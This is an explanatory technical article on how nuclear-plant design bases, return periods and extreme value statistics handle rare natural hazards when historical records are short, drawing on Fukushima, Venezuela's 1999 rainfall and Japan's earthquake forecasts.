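# Beyond-design-basis events and the shortness of historical records

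## Design bases, return periods and the records behind them

In the 1960s, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, to withstand a tsunami 3.1 metres above sea level. Its designers took that height from one event, the tsunami that crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960. TEPCO's later estimates rose to 6.1 metres in 2009, but the tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached 14 or 15 metres at the site, according to a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

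Those design heights belonged to the plant's design basis, the set of events and loads that a structure or system must withstand. The IAEA safety glossary requires that designers take these events into account explicitly, under established criteria, and that the facility withstand them without exceeding its authorised limits. A new US licensing rule, reproduced in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines the corresponding hazard level as the level up to which safety equipment must remain able to do its job. A plant may therefore suffer damage in a design-basis event, provided that its safety equipment still works.

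A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the design basis, or of a kind that the design basis leaves out. An exceedance occurs when the actual load is greater than the design basis. It does not necessarily cause an accident, because engineers normally leave a safety margin between the design load and the load at which the system fails. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, both the shaking and the tsunami exceeded the design values. The IAEA found no indication that the shaking had affected the main safety features, but the plant had no comparable margin against flooding.

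Flooding is especially dangerous to a nuclear plant because a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing decay heat, which can melt the fuel if nothing carries it away. Even after a routine shutdown, plants rely on nearby water for cooling for months (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015, *The Fukushima accident was preventable*). Most of the cooling systems also need electricity for power or control. It comes from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators and, for some hours, batteries. A flood that reaches the pumps, generators and batteries can disable them all at once.

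### Deterministic and probabilistic design

A deterministic design basis is the worst event that engineers consider credible. Synolakis and Kânoğlu describe the usual procedure for tsunamis. Analysts choose a single realistic worst-case earthquake, vary its location, fault orientation and slip direction, and calculate the wave that each variant sends to the site. They do not add up the probabilities of different tsunamis from different places, so the result is a wave height without an estimated frequency. That height depends heavily on what the analysts considered credible.

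In the 1960s and 1970s, estimates of the worst credible event usually started from the worst recorded one. According to the IAEA, the common international practice was to take the largest earthquake on record in the region, increase its magnitude or intensity, and assume that it would strike at the closest possible distance to the site. The increase allowed for errors in the old observations and for the possibility that a short period of observation had not included the largest earthquake the region could produce.

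American regulators wrote similar reasoning into law. Criterion 2 of the US Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which developed from a 1967 draft, requires designers to consider the most severe natural events reported for the site and its surroundings. They must then add "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data. The criterion therefore allows for short records, but it gives no rule for calculating a margin in metres from a record's length. CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 50*, a copy of the regulations, still included the criterion in August 2026.

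A probabilistic design basis starts with a yearly probability chosen by the regulator or designer. Analysts then work out how large an event has that probability of being equalled or exceeded. For a tsunami, they list the faults that could produce one and estimate how often each fault ruptures and what share of those ruptures would send a wave above a given height. They then multiply the two numbers for each fault and add the results.

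Suppose two faults threaten a site. One ruptures every 100 years on average, and 1 in 50 of its earthquakes sends a wave above 8 metres. The other ruptures every 1,000 years on average, and 1 in 5 of its earthquakes does so. Each fault contributes a yearly probability of 0.0002, so the total for a wave above 8 metres is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If the target is 1 in 10,000, the design height has to be greater than 8 metres. If the analysts leave out a fault, the calculated risk is too low by that fault's contribution.

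Target frequencies differ between countries and hazards. In many states the target for natural hazards is 1 in 10,000 a year or less, according to a 2021 IAEA design guide. For earthquakes, Tokai University lecture slides (2024) on a companion guide give a typical range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year, with "maximum credible values" as the deterministic alternative.

In its 2021 guide, the IAEA also asks designers to specify whether a target refers to the mean, the median or some other percentile of the estimates, because the choice can decide whether a design passes. For example, if four of five equally plausible models give a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for a certain flood and the fifth gives 1 in 2,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 with or without the fifth model. That is well within a target of 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 9,300, which fails because the fifth model dominates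 the average.

Practice increasingly combines the two approaches. The same guide recommends deterministic methods and, as far as practicable, probabilistic ones. The new US rule, Part 53, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission affirmed on 25 March 2026 according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*, requires site-specific assessments of external hazards. According to the eCFR text, the frequencies and magnitudes in these assessments must allow for uncertainty in data, models and methods. A probabilistic analysis helps reviewers by stating its assumptions as numbers they can dispute. A deterministic analysis can include an earthquake that nobody has recorded in the region, if the analysts find it credible on geological grounds. Both kinds of analysis take much of their evidence about large, rare events from records of the past.

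### What a return period means

Engineers usually express a yearly probability as a return period, which is its reciprocal. A 1,000-year flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any given year. The return level is the height or flow that floods exceed on average once per return period. Under the usual assumptions, a 1,000-year flood is as likely in the year after one occurs as in any other year.

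The chance of at least one such event over a longer period follows in three steps. If the return period is T years, the chance that a single year passes without the event is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent of each other and the probability does not change, the chance that n years in a row pass without it is (1 − 1/T)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

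A plant that operates for 40 years with a 1,000-year design basis has a 3.9% chance of experiencing at least one event that exceeds it. With a 10,000-year design basis, the chance is 0.4%.

By the same formula, the chance that 100 years of measurements contain no 1,000-year event is 0.999^100, or 90.5%. For a 10,000-year event, the chance is 99.0%. A century of data without such an event is therefore likely under either return period and gives an engineer hardly any evidence for choosing between them, although the two differ by a factor of ten in risk.

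An exceedance that is unlikely at one plant is more likely to occur somewhere in a fleet. If 50 independent sites each have a correctly estimated 10,000-year design basis for one hazard, they accumulate 2,000 site-years over 40 years, and the chance that at least one site sees an exceedance is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or 18%. If each site faced five independent hazards, such as flood, wind, earthquake, ash and extreme heat, with a 10,000-year design basis for each, the chance would be 63%. If the engineers had misjudged a single hazard, so that its true return period at all 50 sites was 1,000 years, the chance from that hazard alone would be 86%.

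Real sites are seldom fully independent. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the 2011 tsunami affected four nuclear plants along about 230 kilometres of coast. Dependence between sites makes exceedances cluster but leaves their average number unchanged, at 0.2 over the 40 years in the single-hazard case. If all 50 sites shared exactly the same events, the chance of any exceedance would drop from 18% to 0.4%, but an exceedance would then strike all 50 together, and each would be looking for outside help at the same time.

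The formula also assumes that the probability stays constant over time, which may not hold. A fault that has just released its strain may be quieter for a while than one that has been locked for centuries, and a warming climate can change the odds of floods and storms. The formula is best used as a check on intuition. Its odds are only as accurate as the return period used, which depends on the record.

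### Instrumental, historical and geological records

Three kinds of record are relevant, and the longer ones are less accurate. *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (Okamura, 2012) charts all three for earthquakes in Japan, where the written record is unusually long.

The instrumental record, from seismometers and gauges, is the most accurate of the three, but for earthquakes it covers only about 100 years.

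The historical record consists of written accounts and marks that people left. In Japan the oldest description of an earthquake dates from AD 599, but early entries are sparse, and Okamura considers the record good enough in quality and volume only for the roughly 400 years since the Edo period began in 1603. Written accounts usually give the date and the damaged area fairly accurately, but they often lack the detail needed to establish how large the earthquake was. For instance, a court chronicle describes the great Jogan earthquake of 869 in north-eastern Japan, with shaking so strong that people could not stand and a tsunami that flooded far inland. Nobody could tell from the text alone how large the tsunami was or how the damage was distributed.

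Paleo-evidence, or the geological record, consists of traces in the ground, such as sand layers left by tsunamis or offsets along a fault. It covers several thousand years, but its dates are uncertain, and researchers have to infer the size of an event from the traces it left.

How long a record needs to be depends on how often the events happen. Okamura plots these intervals on the same chart. Great earthquakes of about magnitude 8 in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, often recur every few decades to 200 years, so written history can include several of them. Japanese documents record nine along the Tokai and Nankai coasts in over a thousand years. Giant earthquakes that break several segments of a plate boundary at once are rarer, and individual inland faults may slip only once in a thousand years or more. Only the geological record reliably spans more than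 one of these longer intervals.

The length of a record also varies within one country. On Hokkaido, in Japan's far north, earthquakes of around magnitude 8 occur at intervals of several decades to 100 years. Sand layers there extend further inland than any recorded tsunami reached. Researchers inferred from these layers that a larger earthquake, of about magnitude 8.5, recurs roughly every 500 years. The last one probably struck in the 17th century, but no document in Hokkaido mentions it because the region's written history is too short.

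The formula for return periods shows how much a record of each length can be expected to miss. The table uses 3,000 years as a round figure for the length of a good geological record.

| Return period of the event | Chance of at least one in 40 years of operation | Chance that a 100-year record contains none | Chance that a 400-year record contains none | Chance that a 3,000-year record contains none |
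|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 33.1% | 36.6% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 3.9% | 90.5% | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 years | 0.4% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 74.1% |

These figures assume that a record preserves every event in its span, which is optimistic for written accounts and even more so for sand deposits. Even on that assumption, a 500-year event has a 45% chance of being absent from 400 years of good documents. Okamura notes that the known earthquakes along Japan's north-eastern Pacific coast, outside the Sanriku area in the north, had magnitudes of 7 to 8. They were known mostly from documents since 1603, and none had reached magnitude 9. The absence of larger earthquakes from those documents was weak evidence that they did not occur.

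A record must cover about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of containing at least one 1,000-year event, and geological records sometimes do. For a 10,000-year event, the size many regulators ask for, it must cover about 30,000 years. This is far longer than any record on Okamura's chart, so engineers generally estimate the size of such an event by fitting a statistical distribution to smaller, more frequent ones.

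## Extrapolating rare extremes from a short record

An engineer estimates a 10,000-year flood height from 50 years of measurements by fitting a distribution to the extremes in the record and reading the height off the fitted curve, well beyond the highest point in the data. The method has a sound mathematical basis, but its result depends heavily on the distribution's shape parameter, which nobody can estimate precisely from 50 years of data.

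### Fitting a distribution to the extremes

The simplest way to pick out the extremes is to keep the highest value of each year, so that 50 years of tide-gauge readings become 50 yearly maxima. This wastes data, because a stormy year may contain several floods higher than the maximum of a calm one. The peaks-over-threshold method instead keeps every peak above a chosen level. A low threshold lets in ordinary events that may follow a different pattern, and a high one leaves few peaks to fit. One storm can also keep the water above the threshold for days, so analysts usually group neighbouring readings into clusters and keep only the highest of each. Süveges and Davison (2010), in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis*, warn that a poor choice of threshold or cluster spacing gives poor results, and devise statistical tests for both.

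Analysts use the extreme value theorem to choose which distribution to fit to the maxima of large blocks of measurements, such as a year of daily readings. If the distribution of the maximum, rescaled by suitable constants, approaches a limit as the block grows, and that limit is more than a single fixed value, then it must belong to the generalised extreme value (GEV) family, whatever distribution the individual measurements follow. The basic theorem requires measurements that are independent and come from the same distribution. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) uses a broader version, which allows some dependence between neighbouring measurements as long as it fades quickly and the statistics stay constant over time.

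The GEV distribution gives the probability that a yearly maximum is no higher than z:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location parameter μ sets where typical yearly maxima lie, and the scale parameter σ sets how widely they spread. The shape parameter ξ controls how slowly the probability of larger events falls. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}, and each tenfold increase in return period adds roughly the same height. When ξ is positive, each tenfold increase adds more than the last, and the height has no upper limit. When ξ is negative, the height levels off towards a maximum of μ − σ/ξ.

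Peaks over a high threshold follow a related formula, the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that a peak rises above the threshold by no more than y:

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/τ)^(−1/ξ)

It has the same shape parameter ξ as the GEV distribution but its own scale parameter τ. The analyst also needs the average number of peaks per year to convert the result into yearly probabilities.

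To find the T-year return level from yearly maxima, the analyst sets G(z) equal to 1 − 1/T and solves for z:

z = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

When ξ is 0, this becomes μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)].

The theorem describes what happens as blocks grow without end, but a year has only 365 days. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, conclude that extrapolation far beyond the data is therefore inevitably biased. They also simulated samples of 20 to 50 values from known distributions and fitted the formulas by maximum likelihood. This standard method picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. With peaks over threshold, the fitted shape parameter tended to be too low, so extrapolating too far would usually underestimate extreme events. This bias was much smaller with yearly maxima.

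### How the shape parameter decides the answer

Suppose yearly maximum water levels at a site follow a distribution with a location parameter of 2 metres and a scale parameter of 0.5 metres. The return levels then depend on the shape parameter as follows.

| Shape parameter | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 m | 4.3 m | 5.5 m | 6.6 m |
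| 0.1 | 3.3 m | 4.9 m | 7.0 m | 9.6 m |
| 0.2 | 3.4 m | 5.8 m | 9.5 m | 15.3 m |

The three curves differ by about 30 centimetres at the 10-year level, where a 50-year record has several observations, and by almost 9 metres at the 10,000-year level. If an engineer assumes a shape of 0 and builds a wall 6.6 metres high, floods will top it on average about once in 685 years when the true shape is 0.1, and about once in 186 years when it is 0.2.

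Published estimates of the shape from records of similar length have large standard errors. Sisson and colleagues estimated a shape of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20 from 35 years of yearly maximum rainfall at San Juan, Puerto Rico, and 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11 from about 65 years of water volumes in Lake Managua, Nicaragua. A standard error of about 0.15 is therefore reasonable for 50 years of data. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an estimate of 0.1 would have an interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4. All three shapes in the table lie well inside that interval.

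The location and scale parameters are easier to estimate than the shape. Across many weather stations, *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) gives a median standard error for the shape about 4.7 times that for the location and 7 times that for the scale. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the record's length. Given the San Juan and Managua figures, an analyst would need roughly 300 to 600 years of yearly maxima to bring the shape's standard error down to 0.05, about the precision needed to tell a shape of 0 from one of 0.1.

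The largest flood on record is not enough to determine the shape parameter either. In the example, the highest of 50 yearly maxima would have a 90% chance of falling between 3.4 and 5.4 metres if the shape parameter were 0, and between 3.9 and 9.4 metres if it were 0.2. A maximum of 4.5 metres would be unsurprising in either case.

Engineers long avoided the problem by assuming a shape parameter of 0. Sisson and colleagues attribute this habit partly to history and partly to the fact that many familiar distributions have the Gumbel distribution as their limit. The assumption makes confidence intervals much narrower because it treats the least certain parameter as known.

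### The Venezuelan rainfall of December 1999

In mid-December 1999, heavy rain on the coast of Venezuela set off landslides and debris flows in the state of Vargas that killed an estimated 30,000 people. On 15 December the gauge at Maiquetía airport recorded more than 410 mm in one day, almost three times its previous maximum. Simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern before the disaster. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) reanalyzed the earlier measurements to see whether a better analysis would have given cause for concern.

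The airport's record contained yearly maxima from 1951 and daily totals from 1961. Sisson and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2003 paper, set out how the estimated return period of the 1999 rainfall changes with the method:

| Model | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian predictive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, yearly maxima | 17,600,000 years | 2,170,000 years |
| GEV, yearly maxima | 4,280 years | 660 years |
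| Daily data above a threshold, same all year | – | 260 years |
| Daily data above a threshold, two seasons | – | about 130 years |

Letting the data determine the shape parameter accounts for most of the change, lowering the figure from 17.6 million years to 4,280. Allowing for uncertainty in the parameters lowers it further, to 660. Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting parameters, as if they were the true ones. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst assumes about the parameters before seeing the data. It then weights every combination of parameters by the prior and by how well that combination fits the record. The predictive estimate is the weighted average of the event's probability over all these combinations.

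Averaging shortens the return period because the errors on the two sides are unequal. For the 6.6-metre wall, the yearly probability of a higher flood is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 685 or 1 in 186, depending on the shape. If the three shapes are equally plausible, the average probability is about 1 in 430, which is higher than the middle value. The heaviest tail contributes most of the average, just as the most pessimistic model did in the earlier comparison of means and medians.

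The last two rows of the table add information that yearly maxima leave out. Daily data include many more extremes, and the two-season model allows different parameters for the wet and dry parts of the year. Under that model, the chance of such an event within 50 years was about one in three. Sisson and colleagues later repeated the analysis without fixing the number of seasons. Using the data before 1999, they estimated an 87% probability of two seasons and a 12% probability of three, and the return period stayed at about 130 years.

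Some of this improvement comes from hindsight. The fits left out the 1999 storm, but the analysts chose the models after it happened, and other reasonable choices could have given a return period of several hundred years. The change from 17.6 million years to a few thousand or less depends much less on such choices, because it comes from not assuming a shape parameter of 0.

Including the storm in the data lowers the two-season return period to about 70 years. This makes the risk look too high, because the disaster that ended the record was also the reason analysts were studying it. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by treating the record as one that would stop at the first day with more than 282 mm of rain. The data were hard to reconcile with a typical 50-year maximum as high as 410 mm only after this correction.

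Belzile and Davison also used the airport data to show how lopsided the uncertainty is. From 142 daily totals above 27 mm, recorded before the disaster, they estimated that the largest daily rainfall in 50 years had a median of 148 mm. The 95% confidence interval ran from 109 to 247 mm, so it extended 39 mm below the estimate and 99 mm above it. They used a profile likelihood, which meant refitting the other parameters for each possible median and keeping the medians under which the data remained reasonably probable. The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus a fixed amount, would have left out many of the high, dangerous values. Even the profile likelihood interval describes only uncertainty about the median, which half of all 50-year maxima exceed.

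The choice of method also made a large difference outside Venezuela. Sisson and colleagues estimated the return period for the volume of water that Hurricane Mitch brought to Lake Managua in 1998 at about 820,000 years with the Gumbel model and 311 years with the Bayesian GEV model. Disasters had drawn attention to both places, but the estimates also differed widely for San Juan, where the record contained no exceptional storm. The 100-year daily rainfall there was 232 mm under the Gumbel model with maximum likelihood and 416 mm under the Bayesian GEV model.

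Hydrologists objected that the Bayesian GEV model's 1,000-year daily rainfall for San Juan, well over a metre, is physically unrealistic, and that designing for it could be unaffordable. Sisson and colleagues accept this in part. A very high return level may reflect the shortness of the record more than the local climate. That makes it a poor prediction of the weather, but an engineer can still use it to see how little protection the data can guarantee.

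### Mixed causes, dependent years and missing data

All these calculations assume that the measured extremes and the future ones come from the same process. A coastal gauge records both storm surges and tsunamis, which have unrelated causes and different frequencies. Suppose that storms at a harbour exceed 4 metres once in 10,000 years on average and tsunamis do so once in 500 years. A 60-year gauge record has an 89% chance of containing no tsunami that high. An analyst who fits a distribution to that record may obtain the storm figure, 1 in 10,000, when the combined risk is about 1 in 480. More years of storm data would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Estimating each cause separately and multiplying the probabilities that each stays below the design height avoids this error, but it requires evidence about tsunamis from outside the gauge record.

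Rainfall can have mixed causes too. *Dragon-kings* (2012) recounts a 2011 analysis in which Süveges and Davison sorted the heavy rainfall events at Maiquetía since 1961 into three types. The 1999 disaster, which killed many people, belonged to a type with long rainy periods and a heavy tail, while the other large events came from local convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms. Most of the large events on record were therefore a poor guide to the disaster.

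Dependence between years reduces the information in a record. Wet or stormy years often come in runs, and a 50-year record may fall largely within a quiet spell. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.3 that dies away steadily, 50 years of data give an estimate of the average only about as precise as 27 independent years would. An analyst who treats the years as independent will report too narrow an interval.

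The largest events also tend to go missing from records. According to Sisson and colleagues, one storm at Maiquetía broke the rain gauge, so the next day's extreme rainfall went unmeasured. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes the country's standard rainfall estimates, has been searching old records for such gaps. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes an observer at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, who wrote down 11.10 inches during Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, which the archive listed as 1.10 inches. In a record of a few decades, one such error can remove the largest value and lower the estimated shape.

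### The dispute over stationarity

A process is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, even if individual years vary greatly. Engineers throughout the developed world had designed water systems as if rivers and rainfall varied within a fixed range, which they could learn from the instrumental record. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change had made stationarity untenable as the default assumption in water planning. If the range is changing, a longer record does not necessarily give a better estimate of future risk, because its early years reflect a different climate.

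The usual alternative to fixed parameters is to let one or more of them change with time. Belzile and Davison did this for Venice, where the sea is rising and the ground is sinking. They used the two highest sea levels of almost every year from 1887 to 2019, let the location parameter rise linearly, and kept scale and shape constant. They found that, despite the trend, a flood above the 194 cm reached in 1966 would remain unlikely in any given year for at least two decades.

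Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, gave the most developed reply to the claim that stationarity is dead. They argue that stationarity is a property of models, and that every useful model needs some part that stays constant, since otherwise past data would have no bearing on the future. A nonstationary model also needs a definite description of how its parameters change, supported by physics or other evidence. If that description is right, the model reduces bias, though its extra parameters make the estimates more variable. Basing it on unreliable climate projections can increase both bias and variability, and a stationary model may then be more useful to the engineer.

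Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) conceded much of this in their response, *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*. They agreed that nonstationary models contain a stationary random part, that extra parameters add uncertainty, and that the climate and hydrological models are uncertain and insufficiently tested. They also accepted that runs of wet or dry years can look like a trend in a stationary process. But they pointed out that the opposite mistake is just as possible. A real trend can stay hidden in noisy data for decades, and an engineer who waits for statistical proof may design a dam for a climate that no longer exists. Some critics had proposed keeping stationary models and widening the uncertainty to allow for climate change. Milly and colleagues considered this a nonstationary model already, because the assumed spread of future values differs from that of the past.

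The practical disagreement is thus about how much weight to give climate projections that nobody can yet test well. How much this matters depends on the return period. In the earlier example with a shape of 0, raising the location parameter by half a metre would turn the 100-year level into a 37-year level, which matters a great deal for an ordinary sea wall. The same rise adds only half a metre to the 10,000-year level, where uncertainty about the shape spans almost 9 metres. For the rarest events, uncertainty about the tail can therefore matter more than a moderate trend, although a change in the scale or shape parameter would have a larger effect.

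American practice is moving towards nonstationary estimates. NOAA's next rainfall standard, Atlas 15, will drop the assumption that extreme rainfall patterns do not change. In May 2026, NOAA expected to release preliminary estimates for the contiguous United States by September. A pilot for Montana included a second volume with projections from climate models, but in slides from 2025 NOAA planned a single volume for the full release, with present-day estimates from historical data. That volume would include the measured trend but not the more disputed projections.

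### Pooling, priors and predictive return levels

The most direct remedy for a short record is to use data from other sites. Regional pooling assumes that extremes at neighbouring sites follow the same or similar distributions, often after rescaling for local conditions, so many short records can be combined to estimate the shape parameter. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025), a study of the western Gulf Coast of the United States, explicitly assumes that rainfall at one gauge is representative of rainfall nearby. Pooling also helps with nonstationary models, whose extra parameters are especially hard to estimate from a single station.

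*Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) combined US tide gauge records with computer simulations of water levels at 100 sites along 6,000 kilometres of coast, which improved return-level estimates by 35%. The method assumes that errors in the simulations follow a pattern that can be estimated from the gauge data. The simulations gave the least support for the shape parameter, on which extrapolation depends most, because the link between its simulated and measured values was positive but highly uncertain.

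*Small area estimation of dependent extreme value indices* (2026) pooled rainfall data across areas of Japan, using a model that estimates a separate tail for each area but also draws on data from the others. The highest estimated 50-year return level was 1,271 mm in a day, in an area where the largest daily total from 1980 to 2022 was 764 mm. The estimate could still be right, since a 43-year record has a 42% chance of containing no 50-year event. But it is so far above anything measured locally that it depends strongly on the model and on the data from other areas.

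Pooling adds less information than the number of gauges suggests. Twenty gauges with 50 years of records each do not provide 1,000 independent years of data if the same storms hit all of them. The problem is worse for large tsunamis, because if a fault that ruptures every 1,000 years has not ruptured in the past century, no gauge on the coast will have recorded a tsunami from it.

A Bayesian prior on the shape parameter is another way to bring in outside knowledge. For example, the analyst might treat values outside the range −0.5 to 0.5 as implausible because they are rare in long records. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* found that a prior of this kind greatly reduced uncertainty about the shape, especially at stations with the shortest records, where the prior influences the estimate most. The narrower range is an improvement only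 if the prior is right for the site, and a short record provides little evidence for checking that. The paper also notes that Bayesian and maximum likelihood measures of uncertainty are not directly equivalent, so comparing them is imperfect.

Predictive return levels change how the engineer uses the record without changing the record itself. Suppose an engineer has 50 independent peaks over a threshold, one a year on average, and knows that the shape is exactly 0. The best estimate of the scale is then the peaks' average height above the threshold. Multiplying it by ln(10,000), or 9.21, gives the height above the threshold of the estimated 10,000-year level. Some samples make this level too high and others too low and, as with the 6.6-metre wall, the errors do not cancel out. Averaged over all possible samples, the chance that the next peak exceeds the estimated level is (1 + 9.21/50)^(−50),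 or about 1 in 4,700. Multiplying by 10.11 instead of 9.21 restores the intended 1 in 10,000.

A method with this property is calibrated, meaning that over many uses, future values exceed its T-year levels at the stated rate. Calibration is harder when the location and shape are also unknown. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) used simulations to compare maximum likelihood with predictive levels based on priors chosen for good calibration. In *The predictive discrepancy*, Sweeting and Jewson (2026) then developed a general way to construct such priors. In some simple families of distributions, one prior gives exact calibration at every probability. In others, the best prior depends on the return period, so Sweeting and Jewson minimise an average error across all probabilities, optionally with extra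 weight on rare events.

Sweeting and Jewson's theory assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, whose range of possible values does not depend on the unknown parameters. A GEV distribution with an unknown shape strictly breaks the second condition, because its upper or lower limit moves with the parameters. The theory's approximations also improve as the sample grows, so they are weaker for short records. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) shows that Bayesian predictions converge on the truth as data accumulate, but describes their accuracy as only partly understood. Calibration is also an average over many uses, so the estimated risk for a particular plant can still be too low if its 50 years of data happened to be quiet.

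Extrapolations can be tested against real data only up to the length of the longest records. *The data-driven extreme value distribution* (2026) took 10-year windows from long records of 5-minute rainfall and estimated the 100-year level from each. The GEV estimates varied very widely between windows, and the study proposes a method that does not fix the form of the tail in advance. Engineers who distrust the extrapolation can add older events from documents and geological deposits, or design instead for the largest event they consider physically possible.

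## Assuming a largest possible event

Engineers who distrust extrapolation can instead assume that events above a certain size are impossible, and design for that size. Physical limits exist, since faults have finite lengths and air can hold only so much water. But scientists have often placed the limit at or just above the largest events they knew of, so short records cause errors in this method too. Japan's official earthquake forecasts before 2011 are a well-documented example.

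### The 99% forecast for Miyagi

Off north-eastern Japan, the Pacific plate slides beneath the country along the Japan Trench. Friction locks parts of the plate boundary, and strain builds up for decades or centuries until a locked part slips in an earthquake. The government's Earthquake Research Committee divided this boundary into eight segments and made a forecast for each.

Such forecasts drew on the characteristic earthquake model. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012) set out its usual assumptions in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*: a fault segment repeats nearly the same earthquake at fairly regular intervals, and that earthquake is the largest the segment can produce. A forecaster then needs only a typical size and an average interval, which two centuries of records can supply.

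The record for the coast of Miyagi prefecture consisted of six earthquakes since 1793, the last in June 1978. *宮城県沖地震の長期評価*, the official evaluation of the series by the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, gives intervals of 26.3 to 42.4 years, with a mean of 37.1, and a usual magnitude of 7.3 to 7.5. In the years before 2011, the Headquarters put the chance of another earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years at 99%.

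Most of that confidence came from assuming that the earthquakes recur at regular intervals. A 30-year window starting in January 2011 would end almost 63 years after the 1978 earthquake, 20 years beyond the longest interval on record. An earthquake in that window is nearly certain if the intervals are regular, but the chance is only about 56% if earthquakes with the same average interval strike at random.

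According to The Japan Times (2005), the committee decided that an earthquake off Miyagi in August 2005 was not the expected one, because it had broken only part of the expected area. In *Investigation of the earthquake sequence off Miyagi prefecture with historical seismograms*, Kanamori, Miyazawa and Mori (2006) used old recordings from several countries to compare it with its predecessors. The 1978 earthquake had been 3 to 4.5 times larger, but the 1936 earthquake, which the committee counted as a member of the series, was about the same size as the 2005 earthquake and occurred fairly close to it. Kanamori and his colleagues concluded that the earthquakes differed too much to justify a simple characteristic model.

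The model had also done badly elsewhere. Kagan and colleagues describe a 1985 prediction, based on six earlier earthquakes, that gave a 95% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake near Parkfield, California, before 1993. The earthquake did not occur until 2004. Around the Pacific, forecasts that treated long-quiet fault segments as overdue performed worse than forecasts that assumed random timing. Some faults appear to rupture at regular intervals, but a short random sequence can look regular by chance.

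### How segments limit magnitude

Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its seismic moment, M0, which is the rigidity of the rock times the area of the fault that slips times the average slip. With M0 in newton metres, the magnitude is:

Mw = (2/3)(log10 M0 − 9.1)

A rupture 70 kilometres long and 40 kilometres wide that slips 2 metres, in rock with a rigidity of 40 billion pascals, has a moment of 2.24 × 10^20 newton metres and a magnitude of 7.5. *Source Models of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake and Long-Term Forecast* (Satake and Fujii, 2014) puts the moment of the 2011 earthquake at about 4 × 10^22 newton metres, which gives a magnitude of 9.0. An increase of 1.5 in magnitude multiplies the moment by 10^2.25, so one magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases as much moment as about 178 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5. At one earthquake every 37.1 years, the Miyagi series would take 6,600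 years to release that much.

Dividing a boundary into segments limits the area in the formula, and with it the slip. If five segments that each produce a magnitude 7.7 earthquake broke together, and each slipped only as far as it would alone, the combined earthquake would be no more than magnitude 8.2. But a longer rupture also slips further. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) assumes that length, width and slip each grow with the cube root of the moment, so each roughly triples when the magnitude increases by one. This matters for sea walls because a tsunami's highest run-up is typically about twice the slip on the fault, according to *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012).

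Japanese forecasters knew that fault segments could break together. Ando's 1975 history of the Nankai Trough, south-west of Tokyo, showed that earthquakes there had sometimes ruptured one segment and sometimes several. The committee expected magnitudes of about 8.1 and 8.4 from two of the trough's segments, and about 8.5 if both broke at once (Suzuki, *Quake panel wants another look at forecasts for eastern Japan*). Adding the seismic moments of the two separate earthquakes gives a magnitude of 8.5, so the joint figure assumed no extra slip when the segments broke together. Off north-eastern Japan, the committee had considered only one joint rupture, of two areas off Miyagi, with a magnitude of around 8.

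### Plate age, plate speed and the largest earthquake

A physical theory made the low limits look reasonable. In 1980 Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori compared the largest known earthquakes in the world's subduction zones. As Stein and colleagues recount, magnitude 9 earthquakes appeared only where the sinking plate was younger than 80 million years and moved faster than 50 millimetres a year. This was plausible because a young plate is warmer and more buoyant, so it should press harder against the plate above, and fast movement should add friction. The Pacific plate off north-eastern Japan moves fast but is old. Kagan and Jackson report that the 1980 analysis gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 there, which was still above the official figures for most of the segments.

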